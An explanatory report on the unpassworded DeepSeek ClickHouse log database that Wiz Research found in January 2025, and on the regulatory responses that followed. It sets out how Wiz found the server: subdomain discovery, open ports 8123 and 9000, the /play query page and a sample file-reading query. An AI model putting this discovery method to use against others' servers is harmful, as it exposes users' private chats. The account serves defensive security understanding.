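# The exposed DeepSeek database that Wiz Research found in January 2025

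## DeepSeek in January 2025, and how a log database comes to hold chats

On 29 January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz reported that a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was open to anyone on the internet, with no password. It held more than a million lines of internal records, including users' chats, and DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz warned the company. Security researchers call this an exposure, meaning that strangers could reach the data, whether or not anyone is known to have taken it.

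### DeepSeek's January

In January 2025, DeepSeek was less than two years old. Liang Wenfeng founded it and the hedge fund High-Flyer owns it, according to Protos' *Chinese OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits signups after ‘large-scale attack’*. On 20 January it released R1, a "reasoning" model, which is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) said in its release notice that R1 performed on par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and gave R1 away under a licence that permits commercial use. People could try it on a website the same day, and programmers could use it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

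A week later, on Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store (Michigan Public, 2025). Investors had bought shares on the assumption that leading AI needs enormous spending on chips, but DeepSeek reported costs that were a fraction of its American rivals'. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, a loss that Nusca (2025) put at roughly $600 billion in market value.

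That same Monday DeepSeek began to limit new registrations. On its status page the company blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and told existing users that they could log in as usual, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. DeepSeek didn't answer The Record's questions about where the attacks came from, and Protos reported that their form was also unclear. When the open database became news two days later, CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* also mentioned the attacks, but neither that article nor other reporting that week gave evidence that the attacks and the exposure were connected.

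DeepSeek was also hard to reach. It reportedly had no public relations staff, and Wiz at first didn't know whom to contact, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. CyberScoop got no reply from the company. As a result, the public account of the database comes almost entirely from Wiz.

### Wiz and its interest in the story

Wiz sells security software to companies that run their systems in rented data centres, known as "the cloud". The software connects to a customer's accounts with providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and helps the customer's staff find and fix weaknesses, such as a database that anyone on the internet can read. According to Google (2026), half of the Fortune 100, the 100 largest American companies by revenue, are Wiz customers.

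Wiz also employs researchers who examine well-known companies and widely used software from the outside. In its post on DeepSeek, Wiz wrote that it looked at the company because it had suddenly become prominent. In late 2023, according to The Stack's report on DeepSeek, Wiz researchers had found that a Microsoft AI team had exposed 38 terabytes of data, including backups of employees' computers. This research gets security holes closed. It also advertises Wiz, and a find at a widely discussed company is better advertising than a find at an obscure one. *It's Official*, Wiz's 2026 announcement that it had joined Google, includes research discoveries alongside new products as milestones of the year, and the DeepSeek post is followed by an invitation to book a demonstration.

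Wiz was still an independent company when it published the DeepSeek report in January 2025. Seven weeks later, on 18 March, Google, whose AI models compete with DeepSeek's, announced an agreement to buy Wiz for $32 billion in cash, subject to adjustments at closing (Google, 2025). The deal passed a US antitrust review in November 2025, won the European Commission's approval in February 2026 and closed on 11 March 2026. The companies gave no new financial terms that day, according to SecurityWeek's *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes* (2026), so any final adjustment to the price is unknown. Wiz also had AI customers of its own in January 2025, and by the time of the sale they included most of the leading AI laboratories.

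None of this is a reason to doubt what Wiz observed. Its post names the server addresses, open ports and table columns, which are specific enough that DeepSeek could have contradicted them. The lessons at the end of the post need more caution, partly because Wiz sells security products. It argues that companies are adopting AI services faster than anyone is securing them, and that AI companies should meet the standards expected of public cloud providers. That may well be right, but one open database isn't enough to show it.

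### How a chat message becomes a log line

Messages typed into a chatbot usually pass through several programs between the user and the model, and any of those programs may keep a copy.

When a user asks a chatbot, in its phone app, whether a rash needs a doctor, the app encrypts the message and sends it to the company's servers. The encryption protects the message only in transit, because a server has to decrypt the request before it can process it. A server then authenticates the caller, which means checking that they are who they claim to be. A person using the app usually proves this with a token that the server issued at login. A programmer's software uses an API key, a secret string that lets a program use the service in its owner's name, and attaches it to every request. Anyone who copies the key can also use the service in the owner's name, and the owner pays for that use until the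 key is cancelled.

From there the message goes to a program that prepares the model's input, then to the machines that run the model, and the answer travels back along the same route. Each program on the route usually keeps a log, which is a running record of each request it handles. Here is an invented line from such a log, for a request that came in with an API key:

```
2025-01-15 09:14:07 | chat-api | POST /chat | status 200 | 2.3 s | key=EXAMPLE-KEY | "I've had a rash since Monday and..."
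```

Most of the line records routine details: the time, the program that wrote the line, the address the caller requested, whether the request succeeded and how long it took. The last two fields of the line are dangerous, and they are there because an engineer chose to record the whole request.

Logging whole requests is a natural choice because when a request fails, the engineer who has to find out why wants to see exactly what came in, and recording everything can take a single line of code. Leaving out sensitive data takes more work because logging software treats a medical question and an error message alike, as strings of text. Somebody has to write a rule that drops the message and masks the API key, and make sure that every program that handles the request applies it. If one program lacks the rule, chats will end up in the log again.

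Engineers have another reason to keep the text of chatbot conversations. Status codes and timings explain many failures in an online shop, but a language model can give a terrible answer without any technical error, and the engineer then needs the prompt and the reply to work out what went wrong. Developers have built "observability" tools for this purpose. Docker's *From Security Blocked to Prod Ready* (2026) describes a team that ran one of them, Langfuse, with ClickHouse, the database software that DeepSeek used.

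The number of lines in a log is a poor guide to the number of chats. Many chat APIs keep no memory between requests, so the calling program resends the earlier conversation with each new message, and a single log line can contain all of it. Several programs may also each write a line about the same message, and many lines contain no message.

Reading logs on dozens of separate machines is tedious, so companies collect them in one place. A small program on each machine forwards new lines to a central database, where engineers can search everything with one query. One common forwarder for Linux, rsyslog, has a module for sending logs to ClickHouse. A server accepts connections on numbered channels called ports, and rsyslog's *port* reference page lists 8123 as the standard port for this connection.

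This leaves the company with a second copy of its users' conversations, protected by whatever security the log database has rather than by the app's login. The log database is an internal tool that customers never see and that engineers want to query easily. Wiz found chat text and API keys in DeepSeek's log table, so at least one DeepSeek program must have been recording them, but Wiz couldn't tell from outside which of these habits caused it.

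### ClickHouse and the settings that keep strangers out

ClickHouse is an open-source database that the Russian internet company Yandex developed for fast analysis of very large tables. It is "columnar", meaning that it stores the values in each column together on disk. In a table of requests, it stores all the times together, then all the statuses, then all the texts, whereas a conventional database stores each row together, with the time, status and text of one request side by side.

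The difference is large for logs. Suppose a table has a million lines of about 2,000 bytes each, nearly all of it text, and an engineer wants the number of errors per hour. Counting them requires only the time and the status, perhaps 10 bytes per line. A database that reads whole rows has to read about 2 gigabytes, while a columnar one reads about 10 megabytes, or one two-hundredth as much. Long text therefore takes up disk space but hardly slows down everyday statistics, so engineers have little pressure to delete it.

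ClickHouse normally accepts connections in two ways, and ClickHouse's *Network ports* gives the standard port number for each. Port 9000 is for ClickHouse's own client programs and for traffic between its servers. Port 8123 is for HTTP, the protocol of the web, so an ordinary browser can connect to it. At the address ending in /play, the server offers a page where a visitor can type a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and read the result. The page is convenient for staff, but on an open server strangers can use it too, with no special software and hardly any skill. Such servers are also easy to find. Altinity, a company that runs ClickHouse for customers and isn't affiliated with its makers, warned in February 2025 that anyone can scan the standard ports across the internet.

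A new ClickHouse installation also comes with an account called `default`, which may have no password. Other barriers usually limit the risk.

One setting is the address on which the server accepts connections. Altinity (2019) inspected a fresh installation and found that it listened only on the "loopback" address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. To change this, an administrator has to edit the configuration. An older configuration file that a user posted in the forum thread *Clickhouse client won't connect to server* includes a line that would make the server accept connections "from everywhere", but the line is disabled.

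Administrators can also limit a ClickHouse account to connections from the same machine, or open it to any network by entering the address range `::/0`, according to ClickHouse's *Users and Roles Settings*. The document calls the open setting insecure unless a properly configured firewall protects the server or the server has no direct connection to the internet.

A stranger can connect to the database only if the server accepts connections from other machines, no firewall blocks them, and the account allows connections from any address and has no password. If any one of these conditions had not been met, Wiz could not have got in by this route.

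One common way of running ClickHouse could meet most of these four conditions at once. Many teams run it in Docker, a tool that packs a program and its settings into an isolated container. A database that listened only inside its own container would be useless to other programs, so the loopback barrier doesn't help there. To let other machines in, the administrator adds a short option to the start command that connects a port of the container to a port of the machine. Until early 2025, ClickHouse's ready-made container also had a `default` account that needed no password and accepted connections from the network. On a machine with a public address and no firewall, that one option could put the whole database on the internet.

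ClickHouse changed this after the DeepSeek news. According to Altinity, ClickHouse's developers quickly issued a patch that cut off network access for the `default` account, and they added it to five releases, including two older versions with long-term support. The patch overwrote a settings file whenever the container started, so ClickHouse failed to start on systems where that file was read-only. A second patch let administrators turn the new protection off. ClickHouse security engineer San Tran discussed the DeepSeek case and the database's protective features in a talk at a Singapore meetup (ClickHouse, 2025).

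The stricter default is still in place. ClickHouse states in its current Docker instructions that the `default` account has no network access unless the administrator sets a password or otherwise configures the account. It repeated in 2026 that without a password the account works only from the same machine. Administrators can still override this with the `CLICKHOUSE_SKIP_USER_SETUP` setting, which ClickHouse says makes the account "insecurely available". Because the fix acts through the container's startup script, it doesn't protect servers installed without Docker or old containers that nobody has updated.

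DeepSeek never published its server's settings, so it is unknown whether any of this applies to it. Altinity wrote that Docker deployments lacked protection and that this "played out badly for DeepSeek", but it gave no evidence that DeepSeek used Docker for this database, and its remark seems to be an informed guess. An engineer could also have copied a configuration file that opened everything, or opened the ports for debugging and forgotten to close them.

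## What Wiz found on 29 January 2025, and how the database was closed

### From a list of subdomains to a table of logs

Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, began with DeepSeek's publicly visible addresses. The owner of a domain such as deepseek.com can create subdomains, such as dev.deepseek.com, and point each one at a different machine. Wiz used what it called "passive and active discovery" to find about 30 DeepSeek subdomains that anyone could reach. In general, passive discovery means looking up names in records that others have already collected, and active discovery means trying likely names to see whether a server answers. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a ‘rookie’ cyber error* calls this work a standard mapping exercise. Most of the subdomains led to pages meant for the public, such as the chatbot, the status page and the documentation for programmers.

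Websites normally accept visitors on ports 80 and 443. Wiz tried other ports and found that ClickHouse's two standard ports, 8123 and 9000, were open. Ravichandran, in *Wiz uncovers DeepSeek data leak*, gives the full list from Wiz's post, which shows both ports open on oauth2callback.deepseek.com and dev.deepseek.com.

Nagli then opened ClickHouse's query page, at the address ending in /play, in a browser. The server didn't ask for a password, and the command `SHOW TABLES;` returned the name of every table in the database. Wiz had needed only minutes to find the database and didn't need to exploit a programming error to get in. Nir Ohfeld, Wiz's head of vulnerability research, said that such finds usually take hours of scanning and turn up in a neglected service, while this one was "at the front door", according to WIRED's *Exposed DeepSeek Database Revealed Chat Prompts and Internal Data*.

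One table, `log_stream`, held more than a million log lines, the oldest from 6 January. Wiz singled out five of its columns. Here is how one line might have looked, with each column on its own row. The line is invented, and so are the user and the key:

```
timestamp      2025-01-15 09:14:07
span_name      /internal/chat/generate
string.values  "I've had a rash since Monday and..."  key=EXAMPLE-KEY
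_service       chat-api
_source        /srv/example/chat/handler  "I've had a rash since Monday and..."
```

The `timestamp` column gave the time of each log entry, and `_service` showed which DeepSeek service had written it. The `span_name` column contained references to DeepSeek's internal endpoints, the addresses where its programs accept requests from one another. The `string.values` column held the text of the log, where Wiz found chats, API keys and operational details, all in readable form. The `_source` column showed where the log request came from, and Wiz also found chats, API keys and the layout of folders on DeepSeek's machines there.

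The exposed chats are the obvious worry for users, but an attacker interested in DeepSeek itself might care more about the keys, endpoints and folder names, which together give a partial map of the company's systems. The keys would also have been easy to find. The researchers told WIRED that DeepSeek seemed to have copied the format of OpenAI's API keys, and anyone who knows that format can search a million lines for it with a single query.

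### How much a million lines is

A million lines over the 24 days from 6 to 29 January is about 42,000 a day, or roughly one every two seconds. That is very little for a chatbot that millions of people were trying by the end of the month, even if each message produced only one line, so the table may have held only part of DeepSeek's traffic.

This daily average is rough because Wiz gave only a minimum, "over a million", for the total. It also doesn't show any growth during the month, and it is accurate only if the logs ran without a break until Wiz looked at them on the 29th. The log may start on 6 January because someone switched it on that day, or because the database was automatically deleting older lines. In either case, the start date doesn't show when the database became reachable from the internet, which could have been before 6 January or well after it.

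Estimating the number of chats from the number of lines is harder still. The column name `span_name` suggests tracing, in which engineers follow one request through all the programs that handle it and record each step, or "span", separately. If each chat message left 5 lines, a million lines would represent 200,000 messages. At 20 lines per message, they would represent 50,000. Both figures would be lower if many of the lines came from work unrelated to chats.

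The number of users is even less certain. If people sent two messages each, 200,000 messages would mean 100,000 users. But 50,000 messages could come from 50 programmers whose software sent a thousand each. These examples are hypothetical, but nothing Wiz published rules out either one. Wiz didn't say how many lines contained chat text, how many different API keys appeared or how many people had written the messages.

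It isn't clear whose chats they were, either. The researchers saw only prompts in Chinese but said the database might also have contained other languages, according to Silicon UK. Satter wrote in the Reuters report *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says* that the chat logs "appeared to capture" prompts from users of DeepSeek's free assistant.

One of the host names includes "dev", the usual abbreviation for development, which suggests a smaller copy of the service on which engineers try out changes. (The other name, oauth2callback, refers to a step in logging in to one service with an account from another.) A development system would help to explain both the low volume and the missing password. But a host name is weak evidence. Companies sometimes run real users' requests through test systems, and Wiz described the contents as real chat history.

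### What Wiz observed and what it inferred

Wiz could read the database without logging in and saw chats and API keys there. DeepSeek hasn't publicly disputed either point.

Wiz also wrote that the exposure allowed "full database control", which would include changing and deleting records as well as reading them. The query page accepted any SQL command, so an account without restrictions could certainly have done this. But Wiz didn't describe changing anything, and a responsible researcher wouldn't try. It may have checked the account's permissions, which ClickHouse can list without altering data, or it may have concluded from the open query page that the account had no limits. The claim is very plausible, but Wiz showed less evidence for it than for read access.

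The claims about the rest of DeepSeek's systems are inferences. Wiz wrote that an attacker could "potentially" take plaintext passwords and local files from the server with a query of the form `SELECT * FROM file('filename')`, "depending on their ClickHouse configuration". The configuration matters because, according to ClickHouse's reference page for `file`, the function looks for files relative to one folder, which the administrator sets (`/var/lib/clickhouse/user_files/` in the page's example). For a related function that lists the contents of folders, ClickHouse states explicitly that on a server the path must be within that folder.

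So on an ordinary installation, a stranger could use this query to read files that somebody had placed in the folder, such as a spreadsheet waiting for import, but not the operating system's password file or DeepSeek's source code elsewhere on the disk. The query could have reached sensitive files like those only if DeepSeek had chosen a far broader folder or kept them in the existing one. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it did either.

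Wiz probably never ran the query. The Stack quoted an earlier version of the post, in which the example was `SELECT LOAD_FILE` followed by a file name. `LOAD_FILE` is a function of MySQL, another database program, and Wiz has since replaced it with ClickHouse's own function. If a researcher had run the original command on DeepSeek's server, Wiz would most likely have noticed the mistake before publication.

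The researchers also speculated to WIRED that an attacker might have been able to move from the database into other DeepSeek systems and run code there. Logs can make this possible when they contain internal addresses and keys that work on other systems. Whether it would have worked here depended on what the keys opened and whether the other systems had their own protections, which Wiz could have learned only by breaking into them.

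### How far Wiz looked

Wiz wrote that it ran no "intrusive queries beyond enumeration". Enumeration means listing what a system contains without copying its contents in bulk, as `SHOW TABLES` does. But Wiz clearly did more than list tables. It described the columns' contents, and its researchers knew that the prompts they had seen were in Chinese. Wiz also published some of what it saw. Gridinsoft's *DeepSeek AI Data Leaked, Exposing User Data* reproduces an image it credits to Wiz Research, with a caption identifying the contents as plain-text chat messages.

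Viewing lines of the table was mostly compatible with the claim of minimal intrusion. The researchers told WIRED that they had done the "absolute minimum" needed to confirm the finding without compromising users' privacy unnecessarily. Wiz couldn't tell from the name `log_stream` whether the table contained people's conversations or millions of harmless status messages, and `string.values` could hold any text. Wiz could have counted the lines that contained certain words without displaying them, but somebody had to read a few lines to settle whether the text came from real chats. There's no sign that the researchers copied the table.

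The image is harder to defend on those grounds. DeepSeek could have closed the database without it, and readers could have understood the problem from the post's text, which already named the columns and described their contents. The image did make the finding more convincing and more newsworthy. The people who wrote the messages had no say in the exposure or the publication of the image, though how much the image could have harmed them depends on whether the visible text identified anyone.

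### The warning and the closure

Wiz's researchers had no known security contact at DeepSeek, so on Wednesday 29 January they sent the details to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile that they could "find or guess", as WIRED put it. Computer Weekly wrote that Nagli went through "responsible disclosure channels", which is probably just the standard phrase. Messaging so many people was risky, because anyone who received the details by mistake could use them until DeepSeek secured the database. Waiting to find the right contact would have been worse, though, because the database was already open to everyone.

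Nobody replied, but the database soon became inaccessible to outsiders. Accounts differ on how soon:

- WIRED and Silicon UK reported that it happened within half an hour of the messages.
- Ami Luttwak, Wiz's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Reuters that DeepSeek "took it down in less than an hour", according to Satter.
- CyberScoop wrote that DeepSeek secured the database "within hours".

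These statements are consistent, since a closure that took 25 minutes also took less than an hour. Half an hour is the most specific figure and probably the best one, but the accounts all seem to come from Wiz, so they aren't independent measurements. Because DeepSeek stayed silent, the link between the messages and the closure is an inference, although the timing makes any other explanation unlikely.

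The date of discovery is less clear. CyberScoop wrote that Wiz had found the database "earlier this month", which suggests a gap of days or weeks before the warning. Wiz gave no date but wrote that it told DeepSeek "immediately". If that is right, and the messages went out on the 29th, Wiz found the database that day or shortly before. DeepSeek's sudden fame, which had drawn Wiz's interest, also came mostly after the release of R1 on 20 January. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), is dated 28 January, but it draws on news reports from the 30th and is not evidence of an earlier discovery. The date matters for judging Wiz because any delay in the warning would have left users' chats exposed for longer.

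Wiz published its post the same day, after the database had been closed, so readers couldn't use the post to get in. But this left DeepSeek very little time to deal with any exposed API keys. Closing the database didn't cancel keys that people may already have copied, so DeepSeek would have had to find the affected keys, replace them and tell their owners. Whether it did any of this is unknown. DeepSeek didn't immediately answer questions from WIRED or Reuters, and no later public statement from the company about the database has come to light. Some coverage credits DeepSeek with saying that it "promptly secured" the database, but those words come from Wiz's post.

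### Whether anyone else got in first

Wiz has no evidence either way on whether anyone else found the database. Luttwak told Reuters that it was so easy to find that "we believe we're not the only ones". The researchers told WIRED, a little more cautiously, that they didn't know but wouldn't be surprised if others had found it. Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher who specialises in finding exposed databases and had no part in Wiz's work, told WIRED that others would "definitely" have found it quickly, if they hadn't already.

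Their argument is plausible, because automated scanners constantly search the internet for open ports and DeepSeek was one of the most talked-about companies in the world that week. CPO Magazine also thought it very possible that Wiz wasn't the first to find the database, though it noted that there was no clear sign of abuse. But the argument depends on how long the database had been open, which nobody outside DeepSeek knows. Strangers would have had more than three weeks to find it if it opened on 6 January, but only a few hours if it opened on the morning of the 29th.

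DeepSeek may be able to find out whether intruders got into the database. ClickHouse can keep a record of the queries it runs and the network address each one came from, and DeepSeek's hosting provider may have records of the traffic. Queries from unfamiliar addresses would be strong evidence of a visit, and large transfers of data to them would suggest copying. A clean record would be less conclusive, because an intruder with full control of the database could have deleted the traces. No such records have become public. No stolen DeepSeek chats have appeared publicly either, but that doesn't rule out theft, since a thief who wanted to use the keys or read the conversations would have no reason to reveal it.

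### Errors in later accounts

The early reports that stayed close to Wiz's post were largely accurate. Nolan (2025), in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*, for instance, attributed the findings to Wiz and didn't give a number of victims. Other accounts misdescribed the log lines. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote of "millions of lines of chat history", although Wiz had counted over a million log lines of all kinds. Cyber Daily's *DeepSeek exposes 2 databases containing 1m records* (2025) reported a leak of a million chat records. By mid-February, Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025) described the data as "belonging to over one million users". Wiz never gave a number of users, and the arithmetic above shows that one can't be derived from a million log lines.

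Trend Micro and Cyber Daily also wrote that there were two databases, as did Paganini (2025) in *DeepSeek database exposed highly sensitive information*, probably because Wiz's post lists two host names and two ports. But two host names can lead to the same machine, and the two ports are the standard pair for a single ClickHouse server. Wiz, the only party to have described the system from the inside, wrote of one database, and both Paganini and Cyber Daily quote it doing so.

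BeyondMachines lists plaintext passwords among the exposed data, but Wiz didn't report seeing any. Wiz said only that an attacker might "potentially" extract them from the server. Trend Micro wrote that the leak was "not the first cybersecurity attack" on DeepSeek, which implies that the leak was itself an attack, though nobody is known to have attacked the database.

Wiz described finding the hosts by searching for subdomains and checking their ports, a method that works whether or not a company has published any code. Its account doesn't support the idea that source code published by DeepSeek revealed the database's address, though the idea may seem plausible because DeepSeek had released its models for anyone to download.

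## What regulators did, from January 2025 to the end of 2026

No authority is publicly known to have opened a case because of the exposed database. Many authorities questioned DeepSeek or restricted its chatbot in the same weeks, but they mostly cited the company's privacy policy, its storage of data in China and the risk that the Chinese government could read that data. South Korea may be an exception, because its regulator seems to have looked at the kind of flaw that Wiz found.

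### Italy's order of 30 January

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first, before Wiz published anything. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, whether it stored the data in China, and what information it used to train its models. *IA* (2025), the Garante's press release announcing these questions, gave the company 20 days to answer and included no question about security failures.

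DeepSeek answered the next day, though it didn't answer Wiz's messages that day. According to the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek said that it hadn't entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, didn't apply to it.

The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU. Merely being able to open a website in Italy isn't enough to meet this test. On 30 January the Garante found that the app was no longer in the stores, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in. It concluded that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service in Italy. The order contains little reasoning on this point, but the conclusion is hard to dispute, since the app had been available in Italian stores until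 DeepSeek removed it.

That day the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It found these violations of the GDPR:

| Provision | What it requires | What the Garante found |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31 | Cooperation with the authority | DeepSeek's reply didn't explain the main facts about its use of data |
| Articles 12, 13 and 14 | Clear information for the people concerned | The privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English |
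| Article 6 | A legal basis for each use of data | The policy didn't give a specific basis for each use |
| Chapter III | Rights such as access and deletion | People couldn't properly use their rights without the missing information |
| Article 32 | Security suited to the risk | DeepSeek stored the data in China |
| Article 27 | A representative in the EU | DeepSeek hadn't appointed one |

The Garante doesn't mention Wiz or the database in the order, even under Article 32, where the database would have been most relevant. That article requires companies to take measures such as encrypting data and keeping it confidential, but doesn't regulate which country they store it in. A chat database with no password would have been much stronger evidence of a violation than a line in the privacy policy about Chinese servers.

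The most likely explanation is that Wiz had published its post only the day before. The Garante could establish everything in its order from DeepSeek's reply, privacy policy and website. It quoted DeepSeek's notice about "large-scale malicious attacks" only to describe the limits on new registrations.

The Garante imposed the measure, a "definitive limitation" of processing, urgently while its inquiry was still open, and reserved the right to take further measures. The GDPR allows both temporary and definitive limitations, and "definitive" means that the limitation has no end date, not that the inquiry is over. The Garante announced the block and the inquiry together in its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

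The order took effect when DeepSeek received it. It was addressed to two DeepSeek companies and didn't require Italian internet providers to block the website. If DeepSeek disobeyed, it could face criminal penalties under Italian law and a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of the regulatory response, reports that the ban was still in force a year later. No fine for ignoring the order and no decision closing the inquiry has come to light.

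### The comparison with ChatGPT

The Garante had also blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and a data leak played a more visible part in that case. On 20 March, a software error at OpenAI let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante mentioned the leak in the press release announcing its measure at the end of that month.

The legal grounds of the 2023 order were missing information for users, no legal basis for training on personal data, inaccurate answers and no age checks. The leak wasn't among them. As with DeepSeek, the Garante acted quickly on defects that it could check from outside. It also called the ChatGPT measure temporary. OpenAI cooperated, added privacy notices and ways to opt out of training, and restored ChatGPT in Italy within weeks.

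After its full investigation, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for failing to notify the regulator of the leak. OpenAI appealed, as Christakis and Raj note, so the decision isn't a settled precedent. But it shows that, less than six weeks before Wiz's post, the Garante was willing to punish an AI company for not reporting exposed chats. The Garante could still raise the same point against DeepSeek in the inquiry it opened on 30 January.

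### Whether DeepSeek had to report the exposure

The GDPR defines a "personal data breach" as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Wiz's researchers read some of the chats without authorisation, so it would do little to help DeepSeek to argue that an open database may not count as a breach if nobody looks inside.

The log lines also have to be personal data, meaning information about someone who can be identified. A message about a rash may not name its author, but if the same line holds an account number or an API key, DeepSeek can trace it to an account. Wiz didn't say whether the lines contained names or account numbers. It saw API keys, so DeepSeek could probably trace at least some lines to a customer, though that customer may have been a company.

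Article 33 of the GDPR requires a company to notify the data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If DeepSeek's staff read Wiz's warning on 29 January, they had until 1 February to do so. The duty doesn't apply if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. DeepSeek could argue that the only people known to have accessed the database were researchers who reported the problem, but it would need reliable records showing that nobody else had.

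Article 34 requires the company to also tell the affected people if the risk to them is high. Chats about health, money or work could meet that standard, especially if they can be linked to a name. When contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the company can publish a notice instead.

All of this depends on whether the table contained data about people in the EU. The researchers saw only a small part of the table, and the prompts they saw were all in Chinese, which many people in Europe also write. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so it couldn't report to a single lead authority and would have had to notify the authority in each country where affected people lived.

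The duty in China may matter more, since Chinese speakers in China most likely wrote those prompts. Article 57 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to act immediately, and to notify the authorities and the people affected, when a leak has happened or *may* have happened. This is broader than the European definition, because an open database can trigger the duty even if nobody is known to have read it. The company need not notify individuals if its countermeasures effectively prevent harm, although the authorities can overrule it. DeepSeek might have relied on this exception because it closed the database quickly, though that couldn't undo any earlier copying.

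There is no publicly known notice from DeepSeek to users or to any authority, in Europe or in China, nor any publicly known Chinese penalty over the database. DeepSeek may still have notified authorities, since companies usually report breaches to them confidentially. A notice to many users would have been much harder to keep secret.

### South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) sent DeepSeek its first questions on 31 January, two days after Wiz's post. At a briefing on 7 February, it advised people to be careful with the service because of "ongoing security concerns", according to The Korea Times' *Korea advises caution over DeepSeek use due to security concerns* (2025). Several ministries had blocked DeepSeek that week. The PIPC may have been reacting to the exposed database, but the timing is equally consistent with concern about data going to China.

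DeepSeek responded very differently to the PIPC than it had to the Garante. It conceded that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and it accepted the PIPC's recommendation to suspend the service while it made improvements. Fortune (2025) reported that Korean app stores removed the app at 6 p.m. on 15 February, but that people who already had it could keep using it.

The PIPC reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking the users or mentioning it in the privacy policy. DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts and information about their devices to one of the Chinese companies, Volcano Engine, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used the service to improve security and the user experience. The PIPC answered that those purposes didn't require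 the prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the PIPC estimated that the transfers may have affected 1.5 million users, based on about 50,000 daily users over a month. The estimate appears to be 50,000 multiplied by 30 days, which would count a daily user 30 times, so the number of different people was probably much lower.

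These transfers were separate from the exposure. DeepSeek's own software sent the data to ByteDance, a company DeepSeek had chosen, whereas the database was open to everyone, presumably by mistake. The two are easy to confuse. The Korea Times' *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance* (2025), for example, described user data as "leaked to ByteDance". The same prompt could have been both transferred and exposed.

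The PIPC also looked at security, the part of its review that came closest to addressing the exposed database. DeepSeek had fixed several vulnerabilities that foreign media had criticised, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Christakis and Raj add that the fixes concerned matters such as "access controls around development environments". The PIPC may well have had Wiz's finding in mind, since the database had no password and one of the two addresses where Wiz found it was dev.deepseek.com.

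But neither account mentions Wiz or the database, and foreign media had reported other flaws in DeepSeek's app. DeepSeek had closed the database two days before the PIPC sent its first questions, so if the PIPC did follow up on Wiz's finding, it was checking whether DeepSeek had dealt with the cause.

The PIPC's advice on security was fairly mild. It issues "correction recommendations" for clear violations of the law and "improvement recommendations" where a violation is unclear, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* explains. The PIPC used correction recommendations to tell DeepSeek to find a legal basis for its transfers abroad, destroy the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine and publish its privacy policy in Korean. It used only an improvement recommendation to call for better security across all systems that handle personal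 data. So even if the PIPC considered the exposed database, it didn't treat DeepSeek's security as a clear violation.

DeepSeek's app returned to Korean stores on 28 April. The PIPC couldn't yet confirm that DeepSeek had deleted the prompts, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The PIPC planned at least two follow-up checks. In June 2025 it included DeepSeek among 50 services whose privacy policies it would assess, according to MLex's *OpenAI, DeepSeek among businesses to face privacy-policy review in South Korea* (2025).

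Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*, an entry in an online policy tracker, marks the Korean case as concluded on 27 November 2025, but the event on that date was a competition for good public administration, not a ruling. The PIPC continued to scrutinize the company. DeepSeek did poorly in the privacy-policy assessment, and in a follow-up the PIPC found that it had answered Korean users' questions about their data in Chinese. On 9 September 2026 the PIPC recommended that DeepSeek and four other companies improve how they handle such requests, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026).

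### Other inquiries and bans on government devices

Ireland's data protection authority sent DeepSeek a written request on 29 January 2025, and the French authority announced the next day that it would question the company. The Dutch authority warned on 3 February that people's prompts and documents could end up on a Chinese server. The Irish authority hasn't published any result of its request, according to Christakis and Raj.

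German authorities began a coordinated investigation on 14 February, and the Berlin authority went furthest. In May it asked DeepSeek to bring its data transfers to China into line with the GDPR or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did neither, and on 27 June the Berlin authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms must review content reported this way but don't have to remove it, and both companies still offered the app in Germany in January 2026.

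Christakis and Raj sort the authorities' concerns into five groups, none of which is a data breach: unclear information for users, data going to China, training on users' data, the protection of children, and the lack of a local representative.

Governments also banned DeepSeek from their own devices, and some did so too early for Wiz to have influenced them. The US Navy told its members on 24 January not to use DeepSeek, citing "potential security and ethical concerns" about its origin and use. The Pentagon began blocking it on 28 January. Later bans had various reasons:

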